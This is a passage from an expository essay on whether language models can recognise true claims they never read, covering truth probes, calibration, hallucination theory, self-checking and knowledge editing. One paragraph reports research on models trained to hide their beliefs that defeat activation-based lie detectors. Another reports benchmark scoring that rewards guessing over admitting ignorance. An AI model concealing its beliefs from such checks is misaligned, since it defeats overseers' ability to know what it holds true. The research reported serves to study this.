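Other methods give similar results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measured how strongly words about falsity could be decoded from a model's activity as it finished reading a claim. In the original model, this measure averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After the model was trained on documents supporting one false claim, the measure fell to 0.006 for that claim but was still 0.324 for false claims the documents didn't support, so the model hadn't lost its general ability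 to detect falsehoods. When Slocum and colleagues applied truth probes to multiple-choice questions about their planted claims, the false versions also tended to score as true.

The way the training text presents a falsehood makes a difference. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, took 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already preferred to their false versions, and trained it to assert the false version of each. One set of training answers came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a description of a world in which the falsehood was true, including what had followed from it. The researchers removed the instructions and the description before training. They then measured

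(average score of the true statements − average score of the false ones) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts).

A positive result means the probe still ranks the true version higher. After training on the coherent stories, the result was negative for most of the facts. After training on the instructed answers, it was positive more often, even though these models also asserted the falsehood when asked. The copies that best preserved the truth by this measure were also the most likely to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. That effect is not specific to how truth is represented, but it suggests that the measurement detects something real.

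Together with the role-play results, this suggests that the signal follows the model's picture of the world, not just its latest statements. Training can change that picture, and training the model on a well-told false story changes it more than training it to assert a falsehood.

### The answer the model expects

The most direct challenge to truth probes comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They group a model's possible replies by the answer they give, and call each group that answer's basin. A basin's mass is the total probability of its replies. If a model writes "Canberra" 50% of the time and "It's Canberra" 20% of the time, the Canberra basin has a mass of 0.7. They propose that a probe applied to answers detects this mass, so it finds the answer the model is most likely to give. Such a probe will look like a truth probe whenever the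 most likely answer is usually right.

They tested the idea by training probes on correct and incorrect answers to questions about science, social bias and safety. They trained some probes on questions where the model gave much more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, and others on questions where it gave much more to the wrong answer. The labels were accurate in both cases. On the same new questions, the first kind of probe beat a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second kind did worse than that baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

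In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the answer in each pair to which the model gave the higher probability. The table gives the share of new science questions on which each probe then ranked the correct answer first.

| Model | Highest average log-probability | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
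| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

A probe can therefore pass a test of correctness without detecting any difference between correct and incorrect answers. High accuracy on ordinary questions is poor evidence that a probe specifically tracks truth.

But these experiments don't rule out a further signal for what the model takes to be true. When a model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer, it may be mistaken. Such a signal would then favour the wrong answer too, and the second kind of training would teach a probe to go against it. The experiments can separate the expected answer from the correct one fairly well, but from the one the model believes much less well.

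A truth probe's results can diverge from the probabilities a model gives to answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true answers a higher probability. The more wrong the training answers had been, the less well a truth probe separated true answers from wrong ones. If probes only detected the probability of an answer, these two measures should have changed together.

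In ordinary conversation, the internal signal and the model's answer seem to move together more. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that researchers fitted to a model's first answers and then left unchanged while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept. We would expect this if the probe tracked the model's current answer, but also if the model's belief had really changed.

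Probes are least reliable when a model's statements conflict with its beliefs, which is when they would be most useful. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hide beliefs and used their written reasoning to verify what they believed. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

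### A correct claim that the text denies or lacks

To detect a discovery, a probe would have to give a high score to a correct claim that the training text contradicts or never contains, and lower scores to false claims that look just as good. In the list of 1,001 conjectures, a probe with an AUROC of 0.82 would rank about 180 false conjectures above the correct one on average, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 would still rank ten above it.

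An open conjecture also poses a problem for a probe that can only label statements "true" or "false", because the probe will give it one of those labels regardless. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a third category, for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, and finds that common linear classifiers don't give reliable results once such statements are included. In a related result from *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), introducing unfamiliar invented statements generally made models' truth judgements less stable than introducing familiar fictional ones did.

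Poulis and colleagues' arithmetic equations come closest to testing claims that never appear in the training text. Even without division, there are more than two billion ways to fill in a three-operation expression with whole numbers below 100, so the training text probably doesn't contain most of their equations, or any statement that they are correct. The best reported figure for the three-operation equations, using the prompt that asked about correctness, was 0.59, which would leave about 410 of the thousand false conjectures ranked ahead of the correct one. The result was much better for single-operation equations, but a model has seen many of those in training.

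The closest experiment on claims that the training text denies is by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. In some of their models, the probe still ranked a true fact above the falsehood that the model had just learned to assert. But the model had learned the fact before that training, so the probe detected an old belief that had survived. To make a discovery, the model would have to reach the belief without having read it.

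No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, although suitable models now exist. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* models, available on Hugging Face, include one trained only on English text from before 1931 and a modern counterpart with the same design and training compute. Researchers could fit a probe to facts settled by 1930 and apply it to claims that most experts rejected at the time. Some of these claims, such as continental drift, have since proved right, and others have not. Since the experts of 1930 rejected them all, a probe that followed their consensus couldn't tell the two groups apart. The modern model should separate them easily, which would check that the statements and the method were sound. If the older model also ranked the correct claims higher, its signal would be tracking the evidence in the old text rather than the prevailing expert opinion.

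*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured the probability that language models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. For the historical models, the descriptions became harder to predict from around the date their training text ended. This test measures what a model expects rather than whether it can tell truth from falsehood, and nobody could have worked out most of those events beforehand. Some of the evidence for continental drift, by contrast, was already in print, and a model trained on it might have been able to weigh it.

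## Can a model tell which of its own answers are right?

A truth probe needs access to a model's internal activity. A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is, or take the probability it gives its answer, and check whether it is right more often when that number is higher.

### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose that two models each answer 300 questions and state a confidence for every answer. These figures are invented.

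| Stated confidence | Answers from each model | Right answers, model A | Right answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

Model A is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Model B is overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) of about 18 percentage points. Its confidence is still useful, because the answers it gives with the most confidence are right most often, and anyone who knew about the gap could correct for it.

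Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A third model could state a confidence of 78% every time and be right 78% of the time. A model that gave each of the 1,001 conjectures a probability of 1 in 1,001 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify the correct one. To recognise the correct conjecture, a model would have to rank it above the others, and AUROC measures this ability.

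### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the classic tests on Anthropic's base models of the time, which had up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Choosing the best of several options is evidently easier than deciding whether any of them is right.

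They then had each model answer a question, showed it the question again with its own answer, and asked whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability it assigned to "true" P(True). The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short computer programs. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

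This worked well only under favourable conditions. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt also showed five answers the model had produced to the same question. For example, if the model names Thomas Jefferson twice as the third US president and three other presidents once each, the repetition suggests that Jefferson is correct. The extra answers helped less with programs and word problems, where two correct solutions may look quite different.

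Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model.

| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
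| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but badly to most of the other tasks. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low chance of success. The last row, on word problems, matters most for discovery because neither version of the model had trained on them. Even after training on four other tasks, the model would rank a problem it could solve below one it couldn't about a quarter of the time.

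It is also unclear how much these predictions reflect self-knowledge, since a model could do well just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

As the birthday example showed, a base model will make up facts when facts of that kind often appear only once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that this follows from good calibration. They consider sentences about who ate what, where and when, such as one saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday.

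Suppose the training text contains 1,000 such sentences, all true, and 500 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else. If we took out one sentence at random, there would be a 50% chance that the other 999 didn't contain its fact. We should therefore expect about half of further sentences to state facts that are not in the training text. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

A calibrated model has to put about half of its probability on such unseen facts. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so almost all of that half goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

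hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods increasingly outnumber facts. The proof assumes that the text contains no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about how probable the facts are, the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

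The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts, such as that 572 is smaller than 120,523. A mathematical conjecture is systematic in this sense, since its truth follows from rules the model has read, and the obstacle is deriving it.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 by linking the errors a model writes to the errors it makes as a judge. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. A language model can take this test without further training. If there are |E| plausible errors, it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

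err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

This holds because both kinds of mistake lead the model to write errors. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects many valid statements, much of the training distribution falls on statements below that threshold, and a calibrated model must put about as much of its own probability there. Valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors must make up the rest.

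Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the text, and a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the valid one, and gets half of the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

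Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling its probabilities above the threshold up or down. But a badly calibrated model can escape the bound. An example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### Does the theorem refute the sceptic?

Even if generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying them, a model can write a truth without being able to recognise it, because the theorem is about rates. A model that classifies badly will often write errors, but it can still write a truth now and then. If it writes one correct conjecture and a thousand false ones, its error rate is 99.9%, which the theorem allows however badly the model classifies. When plausible errors greatly outnumber valid statements, the theorem does rule out a calibrated model that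 almost always writes valid statements but can't tell them from random errors.

Even that is not enough for a discoverer, because a random error is usually easier to reject than one plausible enough for the model to have written. The judge in the theorem is also only a threshold on the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't show how the model would answer if asked whether a statement was true.

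More importantly, the test weights each valid statement by its probability in the training distribution. A true conjecture that has no chance of appearing there has zero weight, so a model could in principle get a perfect score on Is-It-Valid while rejecting every discovery that nobody had yet written down.

### Why assistants guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

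They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, so a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the same model would lose 3 points on average.

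Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the difference between the two ways of scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini appeared more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, according to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, but it was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer mistakes.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. We can use these figures to calculate how often a model is right when it chooses to answer. The 2025 rows use figures from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the 2026 rows use figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which has harder questions.

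| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is good evidence that a current model can tell which of its answers are right. If it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of all the questions correctly. The highest accuracy of any model on the list is 68%, so Gemini 4 Carbon must mostly have declined questions it would have got wrong.

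The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide, because a model can lower it by rarely answering. In an edition of the benchmark from early September 2026, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A fall in the rate means more when accuracy doesn't fall with it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. This suggests that training can remove some of the guessing.

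Short factual questions are also easier than ordinary use. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, web search reduced errors about whether a source existed from 38.6% to 7%, and errors about what the source contained from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, then, a real citation was only weak evidence that the claim was right.

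A model sometimes has useful information about its own reliability that its reply doesn't reflect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the question began by asking whether it knew the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed to decline a problem even when their internal states indicated that it had no solution. Training for reasoning may make this worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that it reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

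In other cases, models use this information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its output probabilities, was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would decline a question as the question's difficulty or other measures were.

### Is judging easier than producing?

People can usually recognise a good novel without being able to write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models may instead be able to produce things without a matching ability to understand them. Its experiments on language and images supported this overall, but the results varied by task.

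For some tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one for mathematical reasons. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one in a large network can take a very long search, while checking a proposed route only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to judge such routes without learning to produce them. In the proof, the model scores an answer by how much training has raised that answer's probability. For example, training could raise the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to one in 100 million. That increase may be enough to distinguish it from wrong routes, but the model would still almost never write it.

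For facts, the gap between judging an answer and producing one depends on how well the model has learned them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as which plant cures an invented disease. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the right answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to judge them.

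When the researchers trained the models on a new answer to the same question, the models stopped giving the old answer but often still judged it correct, along with the new one. The new text had not stated that the old answer was wrong. A model trained on a scientific discovery that replaces an accepted claim could likewise continue to judge the old claim correct.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. These results aren't directly comparable, because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers and a basketball game has hundreds of plausible scores. If the model judged 100 wrong scores for one game at this rate, it would accept about 12 of them,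 so its judgements alone would be a worse way to find the score than asking for it. A low base rate makes discoveries hard to pick out in the same way.

The difficulty of a test also depends on which wrong answers it includes. Davidson and colleagues asked language models whether a song had held a certain position in the American music charts in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. A false conjecture that resembles a theorem should likewise be harder to reject.

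Judging an answer is easier than producing one when a short check is enough, or when a model has half-learned a fact and is shown the answer. It is little easier when the judge has to repeat the work, as when checking the total of a long sum. Finding one subtle mistake in a long proof could even be harder than writing a different proof that works. Many research claims are similarly hard to judge, because no quick test exists and the reviewer has to reconstruct much of the argument.

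### When a model checks its own work

A model's wrong answers are mostly ones it found plausible, so the mistaken associations that produced an answer may also make it look right when the model judges it. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tended to find their own answers more plausible, and that models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. However, Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred answers from stronger models to their own.

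Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models did this poorly, and their answers sometimes got worse. Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right, and its review corrects a quarter of the wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the right ones. Accuracy then falls to 77%, because the corrections add 5 percentage points and the new errors remove 8. A review helps only if the model can identify fairly reliably which answers need changing.

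Huang and colleagues wrote before developers had trained models specifically to reason at length. Such models now routinely recheck their steps, which helps when a check produces new information, as spelling out DEEPSEEK did for DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, a person who suspects a mistake in a sum can redo it by another method.

More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. When Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, more reasoning didn't meaningfully change how often the models produced the right fact or how well they judged facts overall. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept statements, whether correct or incorrect. The Decoder reports that in the three-turn conversations, models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

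### Questions whose answers nobody has written down

Researchers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, because they need to check whether the model's answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their models were judging answers by what is true "according to humans". Kirichenko and colleagues included questions with unknown answers, but they were testing whether models would decline to answer, so a model that had worked out the right answer and given it would have failed.

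Some answers are easy to check even though they have never appeared in print, such as the answers to most sums with long numbers and many small programs written on request. Kadavath and colleagues' models could judge their own work on both kinds of task to a useful degree, so self-assessment doesn't require the answer to be in the training text.

But the models had seen many similar sums and programs. They could have learned that they usually get sums with two-digit numbers right and sums with longer numbers wrong, and so estimated their confidence well without checking the particular answer. Such an estimate would be the same for all 1,001 conjectures if they were equally difficult. The weak transfer to word problems also suggests that a model's confidence would be less reliable on research questions, which differ more from what it has practised on.

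A direct test would record a model's confidence in many open conjectures and compare it with the results as people settled them. Researchers could get an answer sooner from results published after the model's training text ended, provided that it couldn't search for them. They would need many results, because even with 100 independent claims to which the model had given 90% confidence, chance alone would typically move the share that proved right by about three percentage points. They would also need to include the candidates that the model rejected, or they wouldn't know how many discoveries it had discarded.

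## Can a model tell premises from conclusions and give its real reasons?

A model's confidence in an open conjecture would be more useful if the model could also explain what it is based on. If a claim depends on a measurement that turns out to be wrong, somebody has to notice that the claim is in doubt too.

This question involves three abilities, and models are much better at some than at others. The first is labelling the premises and conclusion of an argument in front of the model. The second is keeping track of which claims support which others among the millions it absorbed in training. The third is giving the reasons that actually produced its answer.

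### The role depends on the argument

Whether a statement is a premise or a conclusion depends on the argument it is used in. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, is that if a line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, those two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. Playfair's axiom, which many textbooks use instead, is that at most one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it. Given Euclid's other axioms, either can be used as a premise to prove the other.

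Playfair's axiom follows from the postulate. Given a line and a point P not on it, we can draw a second line through P that crosses the first. Only one further line through P makes the inside angles add up to exactly 180 degrees on each side. Any other makes them add up to less than 180 on one side, so by the postulate it meets the first line. At most one line through P can therefore be parallel to the first.

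To derive the postulate from Playfair's axiom, suppose that a line through P makes inside angles that add up to less than 180 degrees on one side. Euclid can prove without the postulate that the line through P whose inside angles add up to exactly 180 degrees is parallel to the original. By Playfair's axiom it is the only parallel through P, so the other line must meet the original somewhere. They can't meet on the side with the larger angles, because they would form a triangle with two angles adding up to more than 180 degrees, which Euclid can also rule out without the postulate.

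Which of the two statements is the premise depends on the proof under discussion, so neither a model nor a mathematician could identify it if told only that both are true.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's beliefs as a whole have a fixed order of support. Foundationalists think that some beliefs, perhaps those about what one is seeing now, need no support from other beliefs, and that all the rest depend on them. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another, and that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we have some choice about which ones to revise, and in principle we could revise even the laws of logic. A base model looks more like Quine's fabric than the foundationalist picture, except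 that its only "experience" is text.

A language model learns from what others have written, and people also learn most of what they know from others. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that a listener needs independent grounds for thinking a speaker reliable, while those who follow Thomas Reid hold that she may accept what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. Neither view requires her to know the speaker's evidence or remember who the speaker was. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, argued that people seldom keep track of their original reasons for a belief, and would clutter their minds if they tried. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, couldn't say who told them.

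It would therefore be unfair to require a model to recall the source of every claim, but it should respond sensibly when a source or supporting claim turns out to be wrong.

### Labelling an argument on the page

Researchers in argument mining, which means extracting arguments from text, usually call the conclusion a claim. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained three fairly small open models to copy out a text with tags around each claim and premise. In one example, the claim is that the government should try to preserve minority languages, and the premise is that a language is much more than a method of communication.

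Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did best of the three on student essays, with an F1 score, averaged over the labels, of 0.893. This is slightly above the 0.886 that earlier researchers had reported for agreement between human annotators, but the comparison favours the model because the scoring left out passages where it had copied the text wrongly. When Elguendouze and colleagues allowed for copying errors, the score fell to about 0.85. On informal web comments it was only 0.56. Essays tend to have a clearer structure, marked by more words like "because", so some of the model's success may come from recognising those words.

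Without the extra training, the same models generally scored below 0.23, partly because they failed to reproduce the text. The researchers deliberately left out the largest models, so we can't infer from these figures what a current assistant can do. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) reports good results from a series of prompts, the first of which asks a language model for the conclusion.

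Labelling a sentence as a premise does not show which conclusion it supports. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) treats these as separate problems. A sentence can also be a premise in one step of an argument and a conclusion in another. The software in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) therefore takes one conclusion at a time, looks for its premises, and then treats each premise as a conclusion that may have premises of its own. It also uses a language model to supply premises that the author left unstated. A supplied premise may make the argument work even if the author did not have it in mind.

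### Keeping a claim apart from the person who holds it

To follow an argument, a reader often has to take a premise as given without accepting it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests the related ability to separate what somebody believes from what is true. Its benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, however absurd the claim is.

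Models often said no when the claim was false. The published version of *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek-R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Models released from May 2024 onwards could still usually tell true claims from false ones, classifying about 91% correctly, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

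Language models also seem to have a concept of false belief. The newer models were right 95% of the time about a false belief held by a third person, but only 62.6% of the time about one held by the user, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025). A model without that concept should have failed at both.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a simpler explanation. They repeated the task on ten open models, some from 2026, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher for false claims. In 43% of a sample of the models' written reasoning, the model mainly checked whether the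 claim was true. For false claims, models answered correctly 25% of the time when they did this and 76% of the time when they didn't.

Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 48% to 81%, averaged over four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models had mostly been judging whether the belief was true instead of answering the user's question.

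Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, which have improved a great deal on another benchmark. That benchmark gives a model credit for a question about characters' beliefs only if it answers every version of the question correctly. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people.

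The habit of checking facts could still get in the way of research. Someone who asked in 1925 what would follow if continents moved would have wanted a list of consequences rather than to be told that continents don't move.

### What training leaves behind

All of these tests put the relevant claims in the prompt. Claims from pretraining are harder to keep track of. The training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, and passages on unrelated subjects, such as Canberra and cricket, change many of the same parameters. The program doesn't record which passage made which change or link claims to their evidence, and the parameters have no separate place for sources.

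A model can still learn who said what from text that records it. It can report that Darwin proposed natural selection and list his evidence. But it learned that list from text too, and the evidence may not be why it treats natural selection as true. To find out whether a model tracks which claims support which others, researchers have to test whether it infers the consequences of what it has learned, and whether those inferences change when the original claim changes.

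*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) describes a discouraging early result from Kassner and colleagues, who trained a model on artificial text with a built-in logical structure. The model's beliefs came mainly from memorisation rather than from reasoning from other facts, and they depended strongly on how often each fact appeared.

### Combining claims from separate documents

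Some of the missing inferences are very simple. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time.

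The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. Models could reverse a statement when the original was in the prompt.

These models are old, and a reasoning model might work around the problem by listing actors and recalling each one's mother. Training text also usually states well-known facts in both orders. The weakness matters more for a result that appears in only one paper and is worded only one way.

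Models can nevertheless combine claims from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number. Although no document named the coded city (Paris, for example), the models could often identify it afterwards and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased, or worked out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in the weaker model and when the structure to be learned was complicated.

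The two findings are compatible because only some inferences lower the loss. Working out that the city is Paris helps a model predict each additional distance, but naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't help it predict text that always mentions the son first. Pretraining may therefore teach a model the inferences that help it predict the rest of its text, and leave out many that are just as valid.

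The distances served as premises, and the model reached a conclusion that none of its documents stated. This is a modest achievement, since the model only had to choose among cities it already knew, whereas Zahavy's doubts were about forming a principle that nobody had thought of. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could say which distances had led it to Paris.

### When one claim changes

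Researchers have also tried to edit a single fact in a trained model by adjusting some of its parameters. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the facts that follow from the edited one change too. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. On a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, the usual methods often failed to update these implied facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

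Editing a model is an unusual way to teach it something, so this may tell us more about the editing methods than about the models. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave a false baking temperature, its answers to related questions did change. But the documents covered many of the false claim's consequences, so the model may have read much of what it appeared to infer.

It is also hard to say which of a model's other beliefs should change. Suppose a model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Old photographs of Paris should still show the tower if somebody moved it, but not if Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome. As Quine would have predicted, logic requires the model to give up some other belief but doesn't determine which. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) list 12 difficulties of this sort in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. One is that a model which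 imitates many different authors may have no single set of beliefs to edit.

Hase and colleagues then created a setting with known right answers. They generated text from known probabilities, so they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would respond to any change. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of one college's graduates become architects, and 5% of another's. Someone who learns that a woman attended the second college, not the first, should lower the probability that she is an architect from 60% to 5%. The researchers trained a small model on their text and then edited the model. It adopted the new facts, but its probabilities for related facts didn't shift as the ideal reasoner's would have. Ordinary training can leave similar inconsistencies. Davidson and colleagues' models learned a new answer but went on accepting the old one.

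In the experiments on reversed facts and on edits, models reasoned better from a claim in the prompt than from the same claim in their parameters. A model that first writes down the relevant facts, or looks them up, can treat them as explicit premises, but it still has to work out which facts it needs.

### Attaching a source to a claim

Training could also supply some of the missing records. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave every training document an identifier and trained a model to associate the identifier with the document's contents. They then trained it on answers that cite a supporting document. On artificial biographies, the model learned to cite documents it had read without becoming much worse at predicting text. This worked well only when the model saw the documents in varied forms.

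A citation of this kind is useful because readers can look it up. But the model predicts the identifier much as it predicts any other text, so the document it cites may not be the one that shaped its answer. Some answers also have no single source to cite. No one document stated that the mystery city was Paris, and a new conjecture would at best be supported by several sources together.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

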